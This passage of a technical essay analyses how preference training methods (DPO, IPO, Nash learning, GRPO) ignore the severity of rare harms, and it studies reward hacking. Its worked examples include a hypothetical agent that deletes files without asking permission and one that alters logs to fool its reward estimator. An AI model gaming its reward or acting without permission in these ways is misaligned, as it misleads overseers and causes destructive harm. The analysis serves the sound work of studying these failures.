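The natural objection is that real labels are noisy, and that the noise can reveal how much is at stake, as in Kallus's proof. Zhao and colleagues respond with a different version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is proportional to its utility:

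$$P(s_i \succ s_j \mid q) = \frac{u(q, s_i(q))}{u(q, s_i(q)) + u(q, s_j(q))}$$

Under this linear version, a rater picks the better of two responses 90% of the time whether she values them at 0.9 and 0.1 on one prompt or at 0.009 and 0.001 on another. The labels show the ratio between the utilities for each prompt, but not that the first prompt matters a hundred times as much as the second. A standard reward model fits these labels perfectly by learning the logarithm of utility, as it did with the raters who respond to each doubling of a loss.

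The lower bound then rises to order *m*, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof is similar, except that the unimportant prompts can be worth almost nothing, so they no longer contribute the 1/*m* that limited the number of groups to √*m*. The bound is higher even though the labels contain more information, because it lets some prompts matter far more than others, while the √*m* bound holds even when each prompt's utilities add up to 1.

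All of this can happen even when people agree with each other, unlike the distortion that Gölz and colleagues study. Here the prompts correspond to voters, and the model must compromise between them because it cannot tell them apart. However, a few cardinal judgments could remove most of the loss.

### The backtracking experiment

Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be especially serious for reasoning. A model that backtracks stops to recheck or redo a step, often with a word like "Wait". This takes time on every problem and helps only when there is an error to catch, and a model that can't tell which steps are wrong can only decide how often to check. On ten reasoning problems, the vast majority of backtracks by DeepSeek's R1 model served no purpose, according to classifications by Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which the researchers lightly spot-checked. Some tried to fix a step that was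 already right, and others abandoned a sound approach for no clear reason.

Reasoning training seems to make models more robust. On 25 problems, the researchers inserted the word "not" into a model's reasoning every 100 tokens. Accuracy fell from 40% to 28% for an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, but stayed at 56% for a counterpart trained on R1's reasoning. When they instead deleted five characters every 100 tokens, accuracy fell to 24% for the ordinary model and 48% for its counterpart. The two models differ in more than their tendency to backtrack, so the test can't show how much of the protection comes from backtracking.

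To test whether raters would reward backtracking, the researchers took 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a general benchmark. They generated ten answers to each question with Gemini 2.0 Flash and discarded the wrong ones. They then paired an answer that backtracked with one that didn't and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro which it preferred, using two sets of instructions. The standard instructions closely followed those for InstructGPT's contractors, which emphasize correctness but discourage rambling. The short instructions stated that both solutions were correct and asked which was better.

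| Pairs and judge | Instructions | Preferred no backtracking, LiveBench | Preferred no backtracking, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct answer against longest backtracking answer | Standard | 52% | 78% |
| | Short | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest answer of each kind | Standard | 56% | 72% |
| | Short | 70% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as judge | Standard | 74% | 72% |
| | Short | 78% | 78% |

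The judge preferred direct answers in every condition, usually by a wide margin. The margin was smaller in two comparisons, both on LiveBench under the standard instructions, where direct answers won by 52% to 41% and by 56% to 44%. With at most 50 pairs, differences that small could be due to chance. The stronger preference under the short instructions is partly expected, since a judge who knows that both answers are correct has little reason to value the checking.

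The experiment keeps only correct answers, so it leaves out the cases where backtracking determines whether the answer is right. Suppose a direct model is right 80% of the time and a backtracking model 90%, independently of each other. Suppose the judge always picks a correct answer over a wrong one, and otherwise prefers the direct answer 78% of the time. The backtracking model then wins only 34% of comparisons, although it makes half as many mistakes. It should win if a wrong answer is more than ten times as bad as the added length of one answer, because it gets ten more answers right in every hundred.

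The judge was also a language model from the same family as the writer, and the researchers didn't train a model on its choices. The experiment therefore shows that such a judge penalizes visible backtracking. It doesn't show whether human raters do the same or whether preference training would eliminate the habit. Developers who reward only a correct final answer avoid the problem, because untidy reasoning then doesn't lower the reward. Zhao and colleagues are more concerned about tasks such as research reports and trip planning, where success is a matter of degree and people have to judge it.

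### Why raters favour typical answers

In creative work, an unusual approach may fail most of the time but occasionally produce something outstanding. A policy that writes a remarkable story one time in 20 and a weak one otherwise loses 95% of its comparisons with a policy that always writes a competent story. Someone who can generate 20 stories and keep the best would still prefer the first policy, because there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will be remarkable.

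Raters may also prefer familiar writing for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and link it to findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

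where *r*_true is the real quality of the output, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. The probability of the text under the reference policy, π_ref, serves as a measure of how typical it is. An original output that is 1,000 times less probable than a cliché loses about 6.9α from its score, and has to be better by at least that much to catch up.

With this reward, the best policy under the usual KL penalty is

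$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$$

If α equals β, then γ is 2, so a joke that was ten times as likely as an equally good one before training becomes 100 times as likely afterwards. The bias matters most when many answers are about equally good, because it then determines which ones are most likely.

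To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset in which both responses had the same correctness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and at 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero. Some of this effect may reflect real quality, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. HelpSteer's raters graded responses individually instead of choosing between pairs. If raters favour familiar text even when they give grades, replacing comparisons with grades won't remove the bias.

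### Where models lose variety

Preference training is only one of the steps that narrow a model's outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They drew 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning. The Think version, which reasons before answering, lost 62% of the base model's diversity when it learned from example answers, but only another 4% during DPO. The Instruct version, which answers directly, lost 38% in the same first stage and another 23% during DPO. Both finished with little more than a third of the original diversity.

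Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the examples, which came from only two teacher models for Think but from more varied sources for Instruct. DPO also had less to remove from Think, which had already narrowed sharply.

The balance between the effects of learning from examples and DPO varies in other models too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely OLMo 2 models spread their probability when writing stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, learning from examples reduced the spread by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, 25.6% against 14.9%. Some repetition comes directly from training documents. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces a recurring plot about a lighthouse keeper named Elias to its source, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) counts 3,053 stories behind it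 in one open model's post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the human or other target data they should match, so narrowing is not inevitable.

A language model that serves as judge could make the narrowing worse if it came to prefer the kind of writing that the models it trains produce. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two model families at successive stages of training. The models' own stories became more predictable, but when the models judged which of two stories was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the study couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. The trained judges had a more basic problem when asked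 which story was more creative. One of them preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time.

### Diversity and the best of many samples

Rare excellence depends on the upper tail of quality, meaning how good the best outputs are and how often they appear. A model can lose variety without losing its best outputs. One that always wrote the best possible story would have no variety, while another could write many different stories without any of them being good.

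Suppose the quality of a model's stories follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training, and mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5 afterwards. The trained model wins 91% of single comparisons. Its best story out of 100 is better on average too, at 2.75 against 2.51. The untrained model's best story becomes the better one on average only when each model writes somewhere between 400 and 500 stories. Preference training could therefore help nearly every user and still reduce the chance of an exceptional result. Reward measurements sometimes show a similar pattern. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which average reward generally rose throughout training, but the spread of rewards fell sharply after a certain point.

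Karouzos and colleagues found both effects in creative writing. Sixteen outputs for a prompt amounted to an average of 6.9 clearly different stories from the base model and about 2.6 from the trained models. An AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The judge compared single stories, so the results don't show which model's best story was better.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that only variety among acceptable outputs is useful. They asked models for 32 programs on each of 108 open-ended tasks and counted two programs as different if they gave different results on the same inputs. Among working programs, those from preference-trained models were more alike than those from models trained only on examples. But the preference-trained models wrote so many more working programs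 that their overall diversity, counting only valid outputs, was higher. The researchers found a similar increase in creative writing, where an AI judge rated quality and similarity.

This is good evidence against treating every loss of variety as harmful, but it is weaker evidence about excellence, because a program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something. A model could do well on this measure by replacing failures with ordinary successes while losing its few brilliant solutions.

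Mathematics and programming benchmarks show more directly what repeated sampling can find. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Olmo 3's base model answered 56% correctly on a single attempt and the Think version 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, all the models that Karouzos and colleagues tested solved between 94% and 97%. Training made success more reliable but hardly changed which problems the models could solve in 16 attempts. A model that is better on a single attempt can also be worse when someone keeps the best of many. On a programming benchmark, Think beat Instruct 87.7% to 81.2% on one attempt, but Instruct led 98.2% to 95.7% on 16.

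*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites work showing that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers improves a model's first attempt, but the base model solves more problems when both get enough attempts. That training used no human preferences, so pairwise labels can't be the only cause of this loss. Some newer training objectives instead reward the best of several attempts.

Restoring variety can reduce quality. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) measured the quality of models' most novel outputs. Most methods for increasing diversity raised peak novelty but made the most novel outputs worse than the unmodified model's. Only min-p sampling, which removes improbable words as the model writes, improved the quality of these outputs, and it reduced novelty.

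Zhang and colleagues, however, recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing by asking models for several responses with a probability for each, instead of one response at a time. This also raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. A trained model may still be able to produce unusual answers that it rarely gives to an ordinary request. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) instead retrained models to write more varied stories, and three of them also received the highest score in their model family from a reward model for writing quality.

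Even when an excellent story is among the samples, someone or something has to recognise it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese that people had compared, with the texts in each pair matched for correctness, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models agreed with the human choice only 52.7% of the time, while reward models that wrote out their reasoning before deciding agreed 81.8% of the time. Using a standard reward model to choose the best of 100 competent stories could therefore be little better than picking one at random.

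## Optimising a policy: where severity is capped and where errors grow

Training uses a score over and over and makes whatever scores well more common, so the score's limits and mistakes matter more than when it is used once to pick the best of 100 stories. Training methods also differ in how far a single outcome can move the policy. A tight limit makes a disaster count for little, but loosening it can let a scoring mistake dominate the result.

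### One objective with a choice of function

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write several kinds of preference training as a single problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

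Here μ is the distribution of rival outputs, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the probability of winning. The first term has the same form as Zhang and Ranganath's general win rate, with Ψ in place of *h*. The second is the usual KL penalty.

If Ψ is the logit and raters obey the Bradley-Terry model, the first term is the average reward score minus a constant, as it was for *h*, so the problem has the same solution as standard RLHF and DPO. If Ψ is the identity, which leaves probabilities unchanged, the first term is the policy's win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1.

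To find the best policy, fix a prompt and let *g*(*y*) be the average of Ψ(*P*(*y* ≻ *y*′)) over the rivals. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{g(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[g(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

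Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*. For any two outputs *a* and *b*,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{g(a) - g(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

### A reduction of about 150, whatever the harm

Suppose we use the identity function with β = 0.1, and a chatbot's ordinary answers to a question about medicines win half their comparisons, while a lethal answer always loses. Then *g* is 0.5 for the ordinary answers and 0 for the lethal one, so training divides the lethal answer's probability relative to an ordinary one by *e*⁵, or about 148. As in the earlier example with a score gap of 5, a rate of one reply in 1,000 falls to about one in 148,000.

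An answer that always loses because of clumsy wording gets the same reduction as the lethal answer. If the lethal answer does 10,000 units of harm, the remaining expected harm is about 0.07 units per reply. If it does 10 million, the expected harm is about 67 units per reply, but the trained policy is the same. The probability ratio between any two outputs can change by at most a factor of *e*^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A smaller β would suppress both answers further, but it would also let the policy move further from the reference policy everywhere else.

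Training can also favour the action that is worse on average. Suppose the file-deleting agent starts out equally likely to delete or to ask permission, can't recognise the dangerous run, and learns from evaluators who see only how each run turned out. Deleting beats asking 99.9% of the time. Against an even mixture of the two, deleting wins about 75% of the time and asking about 25%. Training therefore makes deleting about 147 times as likely as asking, although deleting loses nine minutes per run on average.

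Using the logit would make this worse. A 99.9% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 6.9, and dividing that by 0.1 and exponentiating favours deleting by a factor of about 10³⁰. The logit has no upper limit, but it magnifies how consistently one option wins, not how much is at stake.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues recommend the identity because the logit can overfit. If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three labels all favour A. If they do, the estimated probability is 1 and its logit is infinite, so the best policy never produces B, however strong the KL penalty. They confirmed this in small simulations with three possible outputs, where DPO drove the probability of an output that never won towards zero at every penalty strength they tried. Real datasets contain many outputs that appear only once. If such an output loses its only comparison, DPO tends to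 eliminate it, whether it was disastrous or an excellent answer that one rater misread.

In standard RLHF, underfitting the separate reward model unintentionally limits this effect, because training usually stops before the model's scores become extreme.

Using the identity gives identity preference optimization (IPO). For each labelled pair, IPO divides the odds of producing the winner over the loser under the trained policy by the same odds under the reference policy, and pushes the logarithm of this ratio towards 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5 for every pair, whether the loser had a spelling mistake or recommended a fatal dose.

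### Making the win rate the goal

Some methods drop reward scores altogether. In Nash learning, Munos and colleagues train a preference model that reads two outputs together and returns the probability that a person would prefer the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The Nash-MD algorithm trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the initial policy, and uses the preference model's probability as the reward.

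One advantage of the Nash solution is that it is more stable when people disagree. Suppose 30% of people always prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 35% always prefer 1 to 3, 35% always prefer 3 to 2, and each group is otherwise indifferent. A Bradley-Terry reward model puts answer 1 slightly ahead, so a policy that maximises reward gives answer 1 every time. If the first group became slightly larger than the other two, the policy would switch entirely to answer 2. The Nash solution for the original population mixes answers 1, 2 and 3 in proportions of 35%, 35% and 30%, and these change gradually with the size of the groups.

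Severity has no more influence than before. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that with a KL penalty the Nash solution satisfies

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]\right)$$

This is the earlier formula with the rival outputs drawn from the policy itself. A policy wins exactly half its comparisons with itself, so at β = 0.1 an output that always loses is again about 148 times rarer relative to one that wins half the time.

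*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning approximates a voting rule from the 1960s called maximal lotteries. For each pair of options *a* and *b*, the rule subtracts the number of voters who prefer *b* from the number who prefer *a*, and enters the margin in a table *M*. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities π over the options such that π^T*M*π′ ≥ 0 for every other set π′, which means that no other lottery beats it on average.

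The maximal lottery always picks A in the earlier three-output example, where Borda count favours B although most people prefer A to either alternative. It also resists Borda count's near-duplicate problem, since adding copies of an option doesn't change the outcome for the others.

These are improvements if the aim is to follow the majority, but the margins in *M* depend on how many people prefer each option, not on how much harm it does. As with majority labels, the lottery would pick A even if A badly hurt the other 40% of people.

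### Beating a fixed answer

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that ByteDance tested on a 70-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, the developers store one good answer, the anchor. A preference model compares each new output with the anchor in both orders, and the output's reward is its average probability of winning. Averaging over both orders cancels any bias towards the answer shown first, so an output identical to the anchor earns exactly 0.5.

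The method raised the overall score on the company's internal tests from 50.9 to 52.3. On public benchmarks, GPQA (difficult science questions) rose from 52.1 to 55.1, but LiveCodeBench (programming) fell from 47.4 to 45.9. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to less reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores without giving better answers. When an output already beats the anchor easily, its reward is close to 1, so further changes aimed at raising the reward add almost nothing to it.

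The same limit applies to real differences in quality. An answer that is far better than the anchor gets little more reward than one that is clearly better. The reward for a fatal answer cannot fall below 0, which is only 0.5 below a tie. As with any win rate, a change that causes a rare disaster can therefore raise the average reward if it also slightly improves answers to the other prompts.

The ByteDance team set the KL penalty to only 0.001, so it hardly restrains the policy. Training could then suppress a disaster almost completely if the policy could avoid it without changing its behaviour on other prompts. The bounded reward causes problems when one habit affects many prompts and training has to trade off better outcomes on some against worse outcomes on others.

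### Normalising rewards within a group

Developers often have rewards with meaningful sizes, such as time saved or money earned, but a common training method can discard those sizes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, samples *G* outputs for the same prompt and gives each one a normalised score:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(r_j - \bar{r})^2}$$

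Training makes outputs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Subtracting the group's mean gives the policy a baseline to improve on. Dividing by the standard deviation *s* puts every prompt on the same scale.

Now suppose *G* − 1 outputs earn the same reward and one disaster earns *D* less. The disaster lies *D*(*G* − 1)/*G* below the mean, and the standard deviation is *D*√(*G* − 1)/*G*. Dividing cancels *D*, so the disaster's score is

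$$A_{\text{disaster}} = -\sqrt{G-1}$$

In a group of 8, a lone failure gets −2.65 whether it loses two minutes or 10,000 minutes, and a lone success gets +2.65 regardless of its value.

The difference can reverse what an agent learns. Suppose that in each group of eight runs, the file-deleting agent asks permission in four and deletes without asking in four. An ordinary deletion earns 1, asking earns 0, and one deletion in 1,000 costs 10,000. The total score of the four deleting runs shows how strongly training pushes the agent towards deleting:

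| Method | Group with no disaster | Group with one disaster | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean and divide by *s* | +4 | −1.5 | about +4 |
| Subtract the mean only | +2 | −4,998.5 | about −18 |

With the division, training favours deleting, and without it, training favours asking. The agent receives the true cost of every run in both cases.

Vojnovic and Yun derive GRPO's implicit objective for the smallest and largest groups. With two outputs per group, the normalised scores are always +1 and −1, so GRPO maximises the probability of beating an output from the previous policy, as Nash learning does. With very large groups, it maximises expected reward divided by the standard deviation of rewards for that prompt. Expected reward includes the disaster's full severity, so the agent would learn to ask if the groups were large enough. In this example, however, each group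 would need more than 7,000 runs, while developers commonly use 8 or 16.

Even very large groups would not preserve differences in reward size between prompts, because each prompt's rewards are divided by their own standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by the same number also multiplies the standard deviation by that number, so the change cancels out. A developer who tripled every reward on medical prompts to reflect the higher stakes would get the same normalised scores as before.

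Dividing by the standard deviation can also make trivial differences look important. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks and gave them a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the variation in reward came from the bonus, and the division scaled it up. The agents' predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to almost zero. Changing the size of the bonus tenfold made no difference. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of agents without the bonus.

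### Rare failures can gain weight

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when rewards record only pass or fail, the division instead increases the influence of prompts that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. If *p* is the success rate, GRPO's update in large groups is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), compared with *p*(1 − *p*) without the division. A prompt that the model fails once in 1,000 attempts has 6.3% of the influence of one it fails half the time under GRPO, but only 0.4% without the division.

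So GRPO can give a rare failure more weight even though it ignores how bad the failure is. Small groups remove most of this benefit. With 8 attempts per group, 99.2% of the groups for that prompt contain no failure, so the model learns nothing from them, and the division raises the prompt's relative influence by only about 40%. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates. With the division, very easy and very hard problems accounted for 24.7% of the training influence, up from 13.9% without it.

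*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the extra weight as a bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts the mean. Dr. GRPO also drops a division by response length that penalises long wrong answers less per word than short ones. With these changes, the update reflects the sizes of the rewards.

### What happens without the division

Several experiments support not dividing by the standard deviation when rewards are graded. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups have the same normalised scores, although the gaps in the first are ten times as large. Training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025)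 found that removing the division improved both quality and variety when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry reward model. When such scores are close together, much of the variation is noise, and normalising amplifies it. The same change had little effect on mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards.

Other results favour keeping some form of normalisation. *GDPO* (2026) reports that a small model rewarded for both accuracy and correct formatting scored 0% on format without division by the standard deviation, 76% with ordinary GRPO, and 81% when each reward was normalised separately. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found that dividing by each prompt's standard deviation helped a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems, but made little difference once the model could solve most of its training set. Using a single divisor for all prompts did slightly worse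 on the hard problems, though better than using none, and it would preserve the relative sizes of rewards on different prompts.

None of these experiments involved rare outcomes thousands of times larger than ordinary ones. With rewards that extreme, as in the agent example, a group containing a disaster pushes the policy about 2,500 times as hard as an ordinary group, so one unlucky run could undo what the model had learned from many others. Developers would need to take much smaller steps or find a way to average over far more runs before each update.

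Removing the division also leaves another kind of competition in place. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on the other outputs in the group, such as a bonus for differing from them. If an unusual output makes the others more distinctive, their rewards rise too. This raises the group's mean, which lowers the unusual output's score after the mean is subtracted. A bonus for being different cancels out completely with two outputs per group, keeps a third of its intended weight with four, and keeps three-sevenths with eight.

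The researchers used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on a set of opinion questions, with two outputs per group, and rewarded it for matching the spread of human answers. The model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each output with the change it makes to the group's average reward. This reduced the error to 0.08. A developer who uses a diversity bonus to protect rare, original answers therefore has to check that the training algorithm doesn't cancel it.

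### Why unlimited rewards are dangerous

Limiting the reward also protects against errors in it. Training searches for outputs with high scores, and some outputs score highly only because the reward model is wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when the KL penalty is enough to prevent a policy from exploiting such errors. They write the learned reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true utility and *X* is the error.

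The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as *x* increases. Formally, *e*^(*ax*) Pr(*X* > *x*) must grow without limit for every positive number *a*. A distribution in which the chance of exceeding *x* falls like 1/*x*³ is heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

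Their main theorem states that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. The proof constructs one. Pick a very high threshold *t* and adjust the policy so that outputs scoring above *t* appear with probability *c*/*t*. This adds at least about *c* to the average. The KL cost is roughly

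$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U > t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose a policy raises its average reward by at least 10 by more often producing outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold *t*. If the original chance of exceeding *t* is 1/*t*³, this takes a KL divergence of about 0.15 when *t* is 1,000 and about 0.0003 when *t* is a million. If the original chance is *e*^(−*t*), it takes about 10 at either threshold. With a heavy tail, the way to raise average reward with the least KL divergence is to produce an extremely high-scoring output very occasionally.

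If the error causes the heavy tail and true utility is light-tailed, such a policy can earn unlimited reward while its true utility gets no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training will find them, and the researchers think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing.

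They also prove that if the error *X* is independent of the true utility *V*, both are light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. A simpler case shows why. If quality and error are independent and follow the same normal distribution, then on average half of any output's score above the mean comes from quality, so selecting for higher scores keeps finding better outputs. When the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score is almost always due to the error alone, so the output is typically no better than average.

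Whether the error is independent of *V* matters as much as how heavy its tail is. In one of their counterexamples, *V* follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is exactly right except for middling outputs, those with *V* between −1 and 1. For these, the error is normal with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet the outputs with the highest scores are nearly all middling ones with large errors. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore raises average utility only towards 1, the top of the middling range. If the light-tailed errors were independent of *V*, average utility would rise without limit.

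### Errors among the highest scores

To see which case applied in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models from that period, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores were approximately normal, as were the larger model's scores for Llama's texts. The larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could have indicated a heavy tail.

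Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also used an algorithm that searches for sequences with high rewards. The highest-reward sequence it found was of little use to a policy. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The KL divergence would have been more than 13, because Llama was so unlikely to write the sequence.

These measurements suggest light-tailed errors in those two models, but only indirectly, because they describe the reward and not the error. A stronger search might also have found higher scores. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising a reward model too hard eventually lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on output quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't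 explain the success of RLHF.

ByteDance's experiment gives more recent, though indirect, evidence that reward models can be unreliable for the answers they score highest. Xu and colleagues chose each anchor by sampling several answers and keeping the one that an ordinary reward model scored highest. As they increased the number of samples from 1 to 30, the trained policy's overall score rose from 39.2 to 41.7. It then fell to 41.3 with 40 samples and 41.2 with 50. They infer that the reward model's highest scores may have been untrustworthy beyond 30 samples. The decline is small, and they didn't have people check the top answers.

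A large reward error can matter even if it is rare. In standard training with β = 1, one of the 20-point errors that Afsharrad and colleagues found would multiply the odds of the worse response over the better one by about 485 million. At β = 0.1, a reward between 0 and 1 can't multiply those odds by more than about 22,000, even if it ranks the two responses the wrong way round.

Developers sometimes reshape a reward before training on it. Xu and colleagues describe Preference As Reward, a technique by Jiayi Fu and colleagues that subtracts a baseline from the reward model's score and passes the result through the logistic function. A response that scores 5 above the baseline receives a reward of 0.993, and one that scores 20 above it receives almost exactly 1, so the policy gains little from the higher score. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

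### Heavy-tailed harm and heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues warn, however, that because returns in financial markets are heavy-tailed, a trading agent whose rewards are capped has no incentive to take huge gains and losses into account. Here the heavy tail is in the true outcomes, so clipping the reward introduces an error.

The two problems can occur together. Suppose a company trains its file-managing agent on an automatic estimate of the minutes each run saves or costs. One policy deletes without asking and another checks the backups on every run, as in the earlier examples. Another spends a minute per run altering the logs, and once in 1,000 runs this fools the estimator into recording a saving of 10,000 minutes. The company considers clipping all rewards to between −5 and +5:

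| Policy | True average | Average reward | Average reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks permission | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes without asking | −9.0 | −9.0 | +0.99 |
| Checks the backups | +9.0 | +9.0 | −0.99 |
| Alters the logs | −1.0 | +9.0 | −0.99 |

With clipping, the log-altering policy correctly ranks below the one that asks permission, but the destructive policy looks best and the useful checks look worthless. Without clipping, the company would avoid the destructive policy, but altering the logs would score as high as checking the backups.

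The company could cap only the highest rewards, because training steers the policy towards outputs with falsely high scores and away from those with falsely low ones. A ceiling of +5 with no floor would rank both the destructive policy and the log-altering one below asking permission. However, the backup checks would still look worthless, because the ceiling would cap large real gains as well as false ones. Without a floor, the agent might also abandon a useful habit if the estimator occasionally recorded a false loss of 10,000 minutes for a harmless action.

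No choice of limits can separate the backup-checking policy from the log-altering one, because their rewards are identical in every run. The company would have to check whether the extreme values are real, for example by having an engineer inspect the servers after any run that appears to save or lose thousands of minutes.

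## Rare harms in deployed models and agents

An engineer can inspect an extreme result only if it happens during training or testing, and many harms are too rare to appear then. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 responses. To collect 100,000 pairwise preferences, a developer has raters read 200,000 responses. On average, two of these will be dangerous, and there is a 13.5% chance that none will be. If the chatbot then writes a billion responses for the public, about 10,000 of them will be dangerous.

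If the dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains no dangerous answer, no label can penalize one, and rating the same 200,000 responses individually would miss the harm too. If it contains two dangerous answers and the raters notice both, each counts as one lost comparison among 100,000. Collecting more responses, or searching for dangerous ones, makes the harm more likely to appear in the data, but the labels still don't record how severe it is.

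Even if none of the 200,000 responses is dangerous, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.5 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion responses would include about 15,000 dangerous ones.

Training can suppress a harm that never appeared in the comparisons. A reward model that has learned to penalize overconfident medical advice may also give a low score to a kind of lethal answer that was absent from its training data, if the policy produces one during reinforcement learning.

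### Rates in real use

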